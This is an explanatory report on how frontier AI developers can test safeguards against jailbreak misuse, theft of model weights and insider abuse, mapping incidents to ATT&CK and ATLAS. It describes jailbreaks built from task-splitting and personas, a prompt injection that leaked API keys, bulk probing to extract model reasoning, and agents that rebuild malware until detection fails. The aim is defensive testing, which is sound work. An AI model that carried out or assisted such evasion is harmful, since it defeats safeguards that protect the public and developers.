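# Testing whether a frontier AI lab's safeguards stop current misuse and theft techniques

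## What it means to test a safeguard

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of the help these models can give a biologist or a programmer is also useful to someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a hospital's network. So the developers use safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures to prevent, detect or stop misuse or theft of the models. (Security writers call these controls.) Testing a safeguard means attacking it with the owner's permission to find out how well it works against the people it is meant to stop.

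A developer that names a threat may have no safeguard against it, or may not know whether its safeguard works. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by the evaluation nonprofit METR, covered twelve companies' policies in its December 2025 update. All twelve set out measures against misuse, and eleven set out measures against theft of the model. It is harder to learn whether these measures work. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, there is no agreed way to judge this.

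In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve such policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries like aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the best was 34%. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. The scores cover only written promises. A low score means that nobody can tell from those promises whether a company's safeguards work, but it isn't evidence that they fail. Meta says in its Advanced AI Scaling Framework that it would deploy a model that contributes substantially to a listed threat when safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated", and testing is how a company validates them.

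### Three dangers

The first danger is theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot get it back. Most safeguards, including account bans, logs, and classifiers (separate models that flag or block prohibited inputs or outputs), run on the developer's servers, so a thief can avoid them. The only safeguard left in the copy is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, notes that further training on harmful examples, sometimes just dozens of them, can undo it. Because the developer cannot repair a stolen copy, a test of weight security has to show that the defenders stop the theft or catch it while it is still under way.

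Misuse through jailbreaks doesn't require stealing the model. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests. The attacker may be an ordinary customer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse more generally from December 2025 to August 2026, and the people involved ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored groups (WDBO, 2026). Because the developer still controls the model, it can close the account, repair the safeguard or withdraw the model altogether. For this reason, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats misuse of such models as relatively low-stakes, on the expectation that somebody will notice small-scale misuse before it grows. That argument depends on detection, which also needs testing, and the developer cannot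 take back answers the model has already given.

Insiders are people who misuse legitimate access, including contractors and suppliers' staff, and the danger is that they carry secrets out. They start behind the outer defences, so a safeguard against them has to distinguish permitted from forbidden use of the same account. Insiders need not be senior. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly. They used models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable. They did not take model weights or reach customer data, but the route had stayed open for several weeks. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes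 that Anthropic now recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names SL4 on RAND's scale of security levels.

The dangers overlap. The easiest way to steal the weights may be through an employee, and stealing them is the surest way to get around the defences against jailbreaks.

### Design and operation

Auditors ask whether a control is well designed, meaning that it would do its job if everyone followed it, and separately whether it operates as designed, day after day.

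A pharmacy might keep its opioids in a cabinet that opens only when two staff members enter their own codes. If the hinges are on the outside and anyone with a screwdriver can remove the door, the design is bad, even if the staff always enter their codes as required. If the cabinet is solid but the night shift has taped both codes to the wall, the design is fine but the operation has failed. Inspecting the cabinet will reveal the hinges, but finding the taped codes requires visiting at night, probably more than once.

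AI safeguards can fail in design or in operation. A classifier has a design weakness if it misses a harmful request because the user reworded it. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons failed in operation. The company assessed them through red teaming and a bug bounty, but The Next Web reported that for eleven months they did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. More red teaming of the classifiers themselves would not have uncovered this gap.

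A safeguard's effectiveness is how much it currently reduces a specified attacker's chance of success or increases the resources the attacker needs. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a safeguard can become less effective as attackers develop new ways around it, so a design that passed testing in spring may fail in autumn even if the company hasn't changed it.

### Ways of testing

Security teams used several kinds of test before AI developers adopted them, and people use the names loosely. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two of them by their use of threat intelligence, which is evidence about what real attackers have done. It defines red teaming as working with an attacker's mindset, but without threat intelligence, to reach a goal undetected. Adversary emulation uses threat intelligence to reproduce what real attackers have done. The table lists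 both with the other common methods.

| Method | What happens | What the developer wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Testers search an agreed system for weaknesses and exploit them | Can someone get through here, and how? |
| Red teaming | Testers pursue a goal, such as reaching the weights, by any route within the rules | Could a capable attacker get there without our noticing? |
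| Adversary emulation | Testers reproduce the documented behaviour of a known attacker | Would we have stopped or seen this group? |
| Breach-and-attack simulation | Software repeatedly runs harmless versions of known techniques against live defences | Do the defences that worked last week still work? |
| Joint attacker-defender exercise | One team attacks while another defends, and the two compare notes | Which steps did the defenders miss, and why? |

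In AI, "red teaming" has a broader meaning than it does in the table. It usually includes any attempt to jailbreak a model, whether or not the testers have intelligence about real attackers or try to stay hidden. The testers may be employees, who know how the model works but share their employer's blind spots, or outside specialists. Some developers also run bug bounties, which pay members of the public for the weaknesses they report.

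The testers' starting access affects the result as much as their choice of method. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, for example by raising usage limits or sharing the model weights. Penetration testers often start inside part of the network for the same reason. A safeguard that withstands a tester with this extra access will probably withstand a weaker attacker. If the tester defeats it, the safeguard may still be good enough against an attacker without that access, and the developer then has to work out how much the extra access contributed.

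All these methods have gaps. A red team that finds one way in has little reason to look for others. Emulation and simulation cover only behaviour that somebody has already documented, but a team can easily repeat them and compare the results over time. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* recommends public test libraries, including the Adversary Emulation Library and Atomic Red Team, so that defenders can run the same checks regularly.

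### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Emulating attackers requires a shared description of what they do. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, learned this during a 2013 exercise at its Fort Meade site. Observers noticed that the red team was not behaving like real attackers. When they asked it to change its tactics, they found that the two sides had no common vocabulary for the request, as the project's leader recalled in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital for cybersecurity*. To fix this, MITRE listed intrusion techniques in a spreadsheet, which grew into ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attacker behaviour against computer networks.

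The exercise was part of FMX, a research programme that MITRE set up in 2010 on a monitored part of its own corporate network. The researchers assumed that an intruder was already inside and judged their work by one question: "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" ATT&CK therefore began as a tool for testing defences.

Entries in MITRE ATT&CK have three main levels. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique as the "how". Stealing credentials such as passwords is a tactic, and extracting them from an operating system's memory or files is a technique. Many techniques have sub-techniques. A procedure is the specific way a particular attacker carried out a technique, including the tools they used. Emulation happens at the level of procedures, because carrying out a technique requires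 choosing a specific way to do it.

The first public version of MITRE ATT&CK, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October 2026 release for company networks and cloud systems, including some new ones concerned with AI.

Strom and colleagues warn against treating a list like that as a checklist of 227 items. Some techniques are things that honest staff do all day, such as looking up a computer's network settings, and an alarm on every instance would produce more alerts than analysts could review. Most techniques can also be carried out in several ways, and a detection rule may catch only one of them. Another limit matters a good deal for AI developers. The catalogue's entries come mainly from public reports of incidents, so it includes nothing learned from attackers who have never been caught.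 ATT&CK also concentrates on outside attackers, so information about insiders has to come largely from other sources.

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a companion to ATT&CK with the same structure. In October 2021 it had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The other two were specific to AI systems and covered gaining access to a model, which can be as simple as opening an account, and preparing an attack against it. By May 2026 ATLAS listed 101 techniques, according to the data in *MITRE ATLAS*. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, while ATT&CK's main releases come twice a year.

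The two catalogues differ in their standard of evidence. ATT&CK leans on what attackers have done, while ATLAS also admits what researchers have shown to be possible. Since September 2025 it has marked which is which, with three labels that MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system.
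- Realized: a real attacker has used it in an incident.

If a team has a week for testing, it makes sense to start with the realized techniques. The team should also test techniques lower on the scale, because AI systems change quickly and a technique can move up between tests.

Ready-made emulation for AI systems is at an earlier stage. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe initial scenarios in which testers attack an organisation's chatbot with prompt injection (instructions planted in the text a model reads). They planned to release the code publicly and link it to Caldera, MITRE's existing emulation software.

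### The form of a testable claim

Testers need a technique to try and a claim that the trial could prove wrong. A useful claim specifies an attacker, the attacker's resources, and an outcome the attacker cannot reach within a given time or at a given cost.

Published commitments are rarely specific enough for a test to show that a company has broken them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the passages that METR reproduces, requires "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before the company deploys a model with High capability. No test result could show that OpenAI had broken this requirement, because the company can always judge the remaining risk to be sufficiently small.

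The same framework does contain some of the missing parts. In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors in creating known threats, and a novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". That supplies the attacker and, roughly, the outcome. For the outcome, testers can substitute something countable, such as usable answers to a fixed set of prohibited questions. The resources and the time have to come from somewhere else. With invented numbers, the commitment might become:

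> Given 40 hours of work, $1,000, two ordinary paid accounts and any jailbreak that is now public, a person with a basic technical background cannot get the deployed model to give usable answers to more than 5 of 50 prohibited questions about known biological threats.

If a tester within those limits gets six answers by the thirtieth hour, the claim is false. The company can then repair the safeguard or publicly change the number to a less ambitious one.

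A claim that survives testing is harder to interpret. The testers may have been less skilled than the attacker they stood in for, or the 50 questions may have been the wrong ones. The claim also holds only for the version they tested. *Towards a Common Standard* recommends a separate report for each major deployment configuration, since a company may offer one model with different safeguards to different customers.

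Red-teaming cannot determine whether the required attacker effort should be 40 hours or 400. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, proposes that testers estimate the effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses that estimate in a model of how far such an obstacle would deter real attackers, and sets a threshold for a given level of risk. This gives a reason for the number, but the reason rests on uncertain estimates of how many people would try and how soon they would give up. Stelling and colleagues want developers to publish such thresholds as if-then pairs, so that if a model's capabilities reach one measured level, its safeguards must reach another.

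Claims about weight security and insider defences can take the same form. A developer might claim that a criminal group controlling one engineer's laptop cannot copy the weights out within three months, or that a contractor with ordinary labelling access cannot reach an unreleased model without setting off an alert the same day. Published security commitments tend to be lists of principles instead, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is impossible to evaluate a company's level of security from such principles.

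### The UK institute's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a sequence of steps for testing misuse safeguards. The institute drew on its own tests of frontier models and consulted developers to write it.

1. State the requirements. The developer takes a rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, and turns it into a demand on itself: safeguards must prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. AISI advises naming the threat actors and the assumptions as well.
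2. Write a safeguards plan. AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which stop a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, from access safeguards, which keep threat actors out entirely. Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures working over time.
3. Document the evidence. This can include red-teaming of single components or of the whole system, runs against existing datasets, and automated attacks. Third parties should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
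4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are together sufficient, and write down the justification. AISI sees value in showing it to outside reviewers and in publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

The first step turns a vague policy into a requirement, but AISI's example is not yet a testable claim because it doesn't specify resources, time or cost. A developer could follow all five steps with a requirement that loose and learn little. A single round of tests before release leaves out the fourth step.

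AISI excludes model theft from the process. A developer can still follow the same steps for theft and insider threats, but the evidence in the third step will then come mostly from penetration tests and emulation of known intruders. The requirement in the first step must also account for an attacker who already works for the developer.

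## Turning reports of new misuse into test cases

A testable claim specifies an attacker, but testers still have to decide what that attacker will do. Reports of real misuse are a good guide. A team can turn one into a test case in six steps: collect the report, extract the behaviour, match it to a catalogued technique, name the safeguard that should stop it, write the expected result, and rank the new test against the others.

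AI developers already do part of this work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's steps as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. "Strengthen" means using what investigators learned to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards. The list has no separate step for repeating the attacker's behaviour against the improved safeguard. A developer that skips this test may not find out whether the improvement worked until the next attacker tries the same thing.

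### From a report to a test

One organisation rarely sees a whole operation. A model developer can watch attackers plan and build their tools, while a security company is more likely to see the tools arrive on a victim's computer. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes a Russian espionage group that used Claude at every stage of its work. The group reached some of its targets through hotel guest WiFi, a method Microsoft had already reported on in July. Google and OpenAI have both drawn attention to illicit distillation, in which someone covertly collects a model's answers on an industrial scale to train a rival model. MITRE has also started to help collect reports of misuse. Cunningham and Dotter describe a Rapid Response Report, meant to get guidance on major AI security incidents to defenders sooner.

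Much of a threat report concerns who the attackers were and whom they attacked. Testers need to know what the attackers did, and in what order. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November 2025, is a useful example because MITRE has since worked through the same case. A suspected Chinese espionage group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used the coding tool Claude Code against about 30 organisations. One action that testers could extract is "searched a database's user table for accounts with high privileges". The order matters because one action often supplies what the next one needs, and a plain list of techniques loses that. CTID's *Blog Posts* describe Attack Flow, with which defenders can turn evidence from an incident into a connected sequence. (CTID is MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense.)

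The next step is to match each action to a technique. MITRE filed the database search under Account Discovery, and logging in with stolen credentials under Valid Accounts. Matching takes judgement. MITRE lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques for the campaign, while Anthropic counted 30 and names three that are missing from MITRE's list, including the exploitation of remote services. Two careful teams could write different tests from the same incident, so it helps to record the passage that supports each match so that a colleague can check it.

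The team should also record which version of the catalogue it used. In April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The security vendor SCYTHE advises defenders to find the detection rules that use the old name and reassign them. It also suggests an exercise to test whether defenders would notice an attacker switching off their logging.

To name the safeguard, a team must decide whose defences it is testing. GTG-1002 got past Anthropic's safeguards against misuse, so a team could base a jailbreak test on the campaign. The group also broke into company networks. AI developers have company networks too, so a team could use the same report to test the security of a developer's model weights, treating the developer as the victim.

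The expected result should be specific enough that two people watching the test would agree on whether it happened. The team should write it down beforehand, because afterwards it is tempting to count a late alert as a success. The table has one row for each danger. The behaviour in the first two rows comes from MITRE's account of GTG-1002. The third is based on the data-labelling contractors who obtained an API key from Anthropic's systems. The time limits and other numbers are invented.

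| Danger | Reported behaviour | Closest technique | Safeguard | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Attackers used stolen credentials to log in to internal systems | Valid Accounts (ATT&CK) | Access limits on the weight store; alerts on unusual logins | The stolen login cannot open a dummy weight file, and an analyst is investigating within 30 minutes |
| Misuse through jailbreaks | Attackers split an intrusion into small tasks and used personas to get past the model's guardrails | LLM Jailbreak (ATLAS) | Classifiers that review a whole session | The system stops the session before the model has completed a third of the tasks |
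| Insiders | Contractors got a key through a flaw and used models outside their assigned work | Unsecured Credentials (ATT&CK) | Limits on which models a key can call; monitoring of its use | The key cannot reach an unassigned model, and the attempt raises an alert the same day |

The insider row fits its technique least well. ATT&CK has an entry for taking a badly protected credential, but the entry doesn't capture the fact that the contractors were allowed to be there. A team that tested only the theft of the key would miss what the contractors did with it afterwards. (Criminal cases against AI lab staff are another source of behaviour for this row.)

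### What 832 banned accounts were doing

A single campaign can produce 30 tests, so a team needs some idea of which behaviour is common and which is dangerous. Of the reports discussed here, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the largest published dataset on this from an AI developer's own records. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to the version of ATT&CK then in force. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, across all 14 tactics in that version. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques.

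Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code so that security software would miss them. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move from one compromised machine to others on the same network (lateral movement).

Between the first and second halves of the year, phishing, which attackers use to get into a network, fell by 8.6%. Account discovery and automated data exfiltration, which they carry out once inside, rose by 8.9% and 6.2%. Over the same period, the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

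That last figure depends on how they measured risk. Their AI Risk Enablement Score runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- Threat (0 to 35 points) covers the clarity of the attacker's intent, their technical sophistication, signals from threat intelligence, and their efforts to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability (0 to 35 points) covers how far the model could enable the harm, and the interface. Tools that can automate actions get the most points.
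- Impact (0 to 30 points) covers the actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's classifiers and investigators.

The score adds threat, vulnerability and impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them, on the reasoning that an attack missing any one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues chose addition to identify cases that deserve defenders' attention, even when one part is absent or unclear. One of their examples is someone who clearly means harm and has built working malware with Claude, but has no known victim yet. If this account scored 28 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, multiplication would give a risk of zero, while addition would give 58. Another example is an inexperienced user who accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. Multiplication would again give zero because there is no intent, even though the model gave help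 that its safeguards should probably have withheld.

As the paper acknowledges, adding the parts gives a score that doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An account that scores 80 is not twice as likely to do damage as one that scores 40. The total can also hide differences that matter to testers. One account might score 50 because its owner is skilled and determined but got little from the model, and another because the model gave a harmless user far too much. The second is a more urgent reason to test the model's safeguards. A team that uses scores like these to choose tests should keep the three parts as well as the total.

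### Why counting techniques doesn't work

Among the banned accounts, the number of techniques used was only weakly correlated with the risk score (0.27), although security teams have often treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a dangerous attacker. In a simple linear model, the number of techniques accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in scores. The number also differed little by skill level. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

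Lateral movement was the technique most strongly associated with high-risk accounts. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. A team that ranked its tests by how often each technique was used would put malware development near the top and lateral movement near the bottom.

GTG-1002, the extreme case, got the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, but Guru and colleagues found that dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. The group stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model run commands, read the results and choose what to probe next without waiting for a person. The human operators set the strategy and directed the final removal of data.

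This is a reason for testers to run some techniques as a connected sequence, at the speed of an AI agent. An alert that an analyst reads after four hours may be early enough to stop a human intruder who takes several days to work through a network. But in one intrusion in the September report, a criminal group went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Defenders could pass a separate test of each technique and still respond too late to stop an intrusion that fast.

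A weakness of these correlations is that the risk score is Anthropic's own judgement, and part of it is Claude's grade of the attackers' sophistication, based on their prompts and use of tools. Guru and colleagues tested the effect of that grade by removing it. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). This deals with one source of circularity, but the other parts of the score are also Anthropic's assessments. The figure of 0.27 therefore shows that the number of techniques is a poor guide to how worried Anthropic was about an account. It doesn't measure how much damage the attackers went on to do, which Anthropic often can't observe.

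### Ranking with ATLAS's labels

A lab can also rank tests by ATLAS's maturity labels, putting realized techniques first, then demonstrated ones, then those that are only feasible. The ATLAS website now has a filter for these labels, and Cunningham and Dotter present the filter as a way to set priorities.

In the July 2026 data, MITRE (2026) labels AI Intellectual Property Theft as realized, but this entry covers training data and other AI artefacts as well as models, so the label doesn't show that anyone has stolen a frontier developer's weights. MITRE labels Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as only feasible, yet cites real incidents in that entry, including a reported $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup.

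As of July, MITRE labeled indirect prompt injection, for example through a website or database, as "demonstrated". The September threat report describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation sandbox, which caused it to disclose the vendor's API keys. This appears to be the same technique used in a real attack. A label is best treated as the minimum known about a technique, and a new report can justify moving the test up before MITRE changes the label.

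Severity should also affect the order of the tests. All three rows in the table are based on something real attackers or contractors did, so maturity doesn't help rank them. The weight-theft test probably comes first, since the developer could never recover a stolen copy. The insider test might still run sooner if it takes an afternoon and the theft exercise takes a month to arrange. A technique that is only feasible deserves an early test if its success would be catastrophic and nobody has tested the safeguard against it.

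### Attackers who test the safeguards

The September report covers fewer cases than the June study, but in more detail. The attacks were mostly familiar ones that used stolen credentials, phishing or unpatched devices. Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique, which helps testers who work from a catalogue of known techniques. The bigger change for testers is how attackers respond to being blocked.

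The Russian espionage group had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it, then prepared it for use again. Defenders used to gain time with each new detection, because attackers had to retool by hand. Anthropic argues that a capable group can now, at least in theory, get around a detection faster than defenders can deploy the next one.

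A test with one fixed tool can't measure whether a detection keeps working as attackers change the tool. The developer should let the testers change the tool after each detection, and record how many attempts and hours they need to evade detection. The expected result could then be something like "the detection still works after 20 rebuilds". A rule that recognises what the malware does will probably last longer than one that recognises a particular file. The rule's implementation coverage, which is how many ways of performing the technique it can observe, is worth knowing before the test starts.

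Some attackers run their own experiments. One unauthorised lab sent Claude more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. The safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of twelve thousand attempts, twelve get through, and one that can be reused is enough for a larger campaign. For this kind of attacker, testers should check whether a successful attempt still works the next day, on another account and at a higher volume, because an average success rate doesn't show this.

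Attackers also come back after being banned. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models from regions Anthropic does not serve. The operator regained access within days and was using new identities within weeks. The platform's developers had also written a test to check that prompts Claude would normally refuse went to a more permissive model instead. An AI lab that relies on bans could reproduce this by banning a tester and measuring how long the tester takes to return with a new identity.

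Other attackers switch to a model with weaker safeguards. The Chinese lab Zhipu gave up trying to distil the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Fable model, and its employees moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. This is some evidence that Fable's safeguards worked. It is also a reason to run the same tests on every model the developer still offers, since attackers can choose among them.

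The criminal group that stole from the evaluation sandbox wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed. Using a model through stolen keys is less serious than copying its weights, but the case suggests that a theft test might start with suppliers and evaluators, since they also hold credentials and a test that starts with the developer's own systems would miss them.

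The report also says that humans directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins. Anthropic therefore treats autonomy and harm as separate matters, which qualifies the June study's emphasis on AI-run attacks. A team should add tests of autonomous attacks while keeping its tests of slower attacks directed by humans.

### Attackers missing from the data

The 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic caught, since Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. A careful attacker who asks for one harmless-looking function at a time might never enter the sample. Anthropic picked the September cases as its most notable and novel, and says they aren't typical, so they aren't a sound basis for estimating how common a technique is.

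Selection could also explain part of the rise in risk. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. The odds of an account in the sample being medium risk or higher rose from about 1:2 in the first half-year to about 5:4 in the second. If the population of attackers had not changed, higher-risk accounts would need to have become about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change for six months, but it's possible if a developer introduces a detector aimed at serious intrusions.

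The authors answer that the requests themselves changed, with more attackers, including people of low and middling skill, asking for help with work inside a network. This makes a real increase more plausible, but the evidence comes from the same banned accounts, so a detector that had become better at spotting such requests would produce the same pattern. Some of the results also appear in Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, but that doesn't settle the question because Anthropic supplied those data. The problem may grow, since Anthropic has expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores and will presumably find more of them next year whatever attackers do.

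Security researchers outside AI also debate how much attackers' techniques change. In a talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued that attackers have relied on largely the same small set of techniques for years, and that these seem to change partly because what defenders can see changes. If he is right, a team should hesitate to drop an old test just because a new report makes it look out of date.

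A developer can roughly estimate how much misuse it misses by having testers open ordinary accounts and imitate the attackers in past reports, without telling its misuse investigators. If the investigators find only 30 of 100 such accounts, the accounts banned for misuse are probably a minority of those being misused. The estimate would be too optimistic for attackers who behave in ways that nobody has reported.

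The ATT&CK catalogue is another source of bias. The researchers counted ATT&CK techniques, so behaviour without an entry could not appear in the totals. The fact that all 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK category therefore doesn't show that coverage was complete. In June, ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. The introduction to MITRE's page on GTG-1002, for example, describes agents carrying out operations with minimal human involvement, but the techniques listed below it are mostly individual actions, such as scanning and account discovery.

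Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic has been discussing this with MITRE. Anthropic is also developing ways to detect autonomous execution that don't depend on the catalogue. In October 2026 MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK, so a team that matched its reports in the spring should recheck them. Where no entry fits, the team can leave the technique column blank and still write the test. For an AI-run intrusion, the row might describe an agent that starts with one stolen login and require the defenders to cut it off before it reaches a second system.

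## Checking that safeguards cover what they are said to cover

A team with a ranked list of tests will want to skip the techniques its safeguards already cover. Security teams often keep track of this on a heatmap, a chart of ATT&CK techniques with green squares for the ones they cover and red squares for the rest. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, concedes that the chart is easy to communicate, but points out that "covered" can mean several things. (Antonia Feffer leads detection engineering at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense.)

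Usually a square turns green because somebody has tagged a detection rule with that technique. Whether the defenders would stop an attacker who used it depends on five questions:

1. Has anyone mapped a rule to the technique?
2. Can the rule see every way of carrying the technique out?
3. Does the rule run on all the systems and traffic where an attacker could use the technique?
4. When the rule sees something, does it raise an alert?
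5. Does someone act on the alert in time?

A classifier that blocks harmful requests on its own doesn't need the last step, but the developer still needs alerts to find out who is sending those requests.

Suppose a lab has rules for 80% of the techniques on its list. On average, the rules can detect 50% of the ways to carry out each technique, and they run on 90% of the lab's systems. When a rule detects an attack, an alert goes out and someone acts in time in 70% of cases. These figures are invented, but none of them looks alarming for a busy security team. Multiplying them gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.252, so the lab would stop about 25% of attempts even though its heatmap would be 80% green.

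Multiplying the shares is right only if the stages fail independently, meaning that a failure at one stage doesn't make a failure at another more or less likely. Otherwise, the same four figures could give anything from zero to 50%. The result is 50% if all the other failures happen in cases that weren't visible to the rules anyway. It is zero if the failures hardly overlap, since 20%, 50%, 10% and 30% add up to more than 100%. An attacker who has studied the defences will also look for the gaps, so even a correct average may be too optimistic.

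On the other hand, an intruder usually has to take many steps, and the defenders may need to catch only one of them. With a 25% chance at each of ten steps, they would catch the intruder at least once about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). This also assumes independence, which is much harder to defend here. If monitoring is off on one platform or in one part of the network, an intruder who stays there can take all ten steps unseen, whereas a rule that misses one technique removes only one chance to catch them. The third question therefore probably deserves more attention than it gets.

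### Several ways to carry out one technique

Feffer calls each behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique an implementation. An implementation is more specific than a technique but leaves out incidental details, such as which tool a particular group used. Her example is the scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at a chosen time. An attacker can create one from the command line, with a scripting language, through a task-definition file, or by editing the Windows Registry directly. Each route produces the same result but leaves different traces, so a rule that checks only the command line would miss the Registry edit.

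The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* (2026) introduced implementation coverage, the share of a technique's known implementations that a team's rules detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8, although the heatmap would show the same green square as for 8/8.

To count implementations, Feffer's team combined the examples in ATT&CK with the public tests in Atomic Red Team, and used a language model to break them down into steps and interactions with the operating system. Like ATT&CK, the resulting catalogue omits undocumented implementations, so if attackers invent a ninth, a lab's real coverage falls but its score stays at 2/8. The score also weights every implementation equally, so it understates the protection of a lab whose rules catch the two that attackers nearly always use, at least until attackers notice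 and switch to others.

Seeing an implementation isn't enough if the attacker can easily change what the rule looks for. Feffer's second measure, detection quality, has two parts:

- Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to evade or manipulate the signal. A rule that looks for one file name has low robustness, because renaming a file takes a second.
- Precision is how well the signal separates malicious activity from ordinary work. A rule that reports every new scheduled task would be hard to avoid, but administrators and software installers create such tasks all the time.

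Precise rules are often easy to evade. The file-name rule is precise because it matches a name that few legitimate programs have, but this also makes it weak, since an attacker can change the name. A team with a hundred rules like it could have an impressive coverage heatmap and still miss an attacker who spends an afternoon renaming files.

MITRE has automated these measurements in a Detection Coverage Calculator. It reads rules in Sigma, a widely used open format, and works out their robustness, precision and implementation coverage from the log fields they use. *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's case study of 144 Sigma rules for Windows Security logs, found that ATT&CK tags alone don't show how deep or how good the coverage is. The Center then studied Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group known for using tools already on its victims'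 machines. It found that high technique coverage of the group's behaviour could still hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in robustness and precision. Precision is especially hard to achieve against such a group because much of what it does looks like system administration.

The calculator helps with the second question and, through precision, a little with the fourth. But it analyzes rules without running them, so a disabled rule would get the same score as an active one. The log mappings are also for Windows, while AI developers mostly train and serve their models on Linux, so a lab would have to build much of the mapping itself to get such scores for the systems that hold its weights.

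A test, like a rule, can cover only one version of a technique. A team that runs one harmless version and sees an alert has tested only that version, but can easily record the whole technique as passed. SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024), from the security company's series on detection, argues that a single test case is insufficient for this reason. It builds on a comparison of five tools that list active user sessions in different ways. Several tools may take the same route through the operating system, so testers learn more from two that work differently than from ten that work alike.

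### What "covered" means in commercial products

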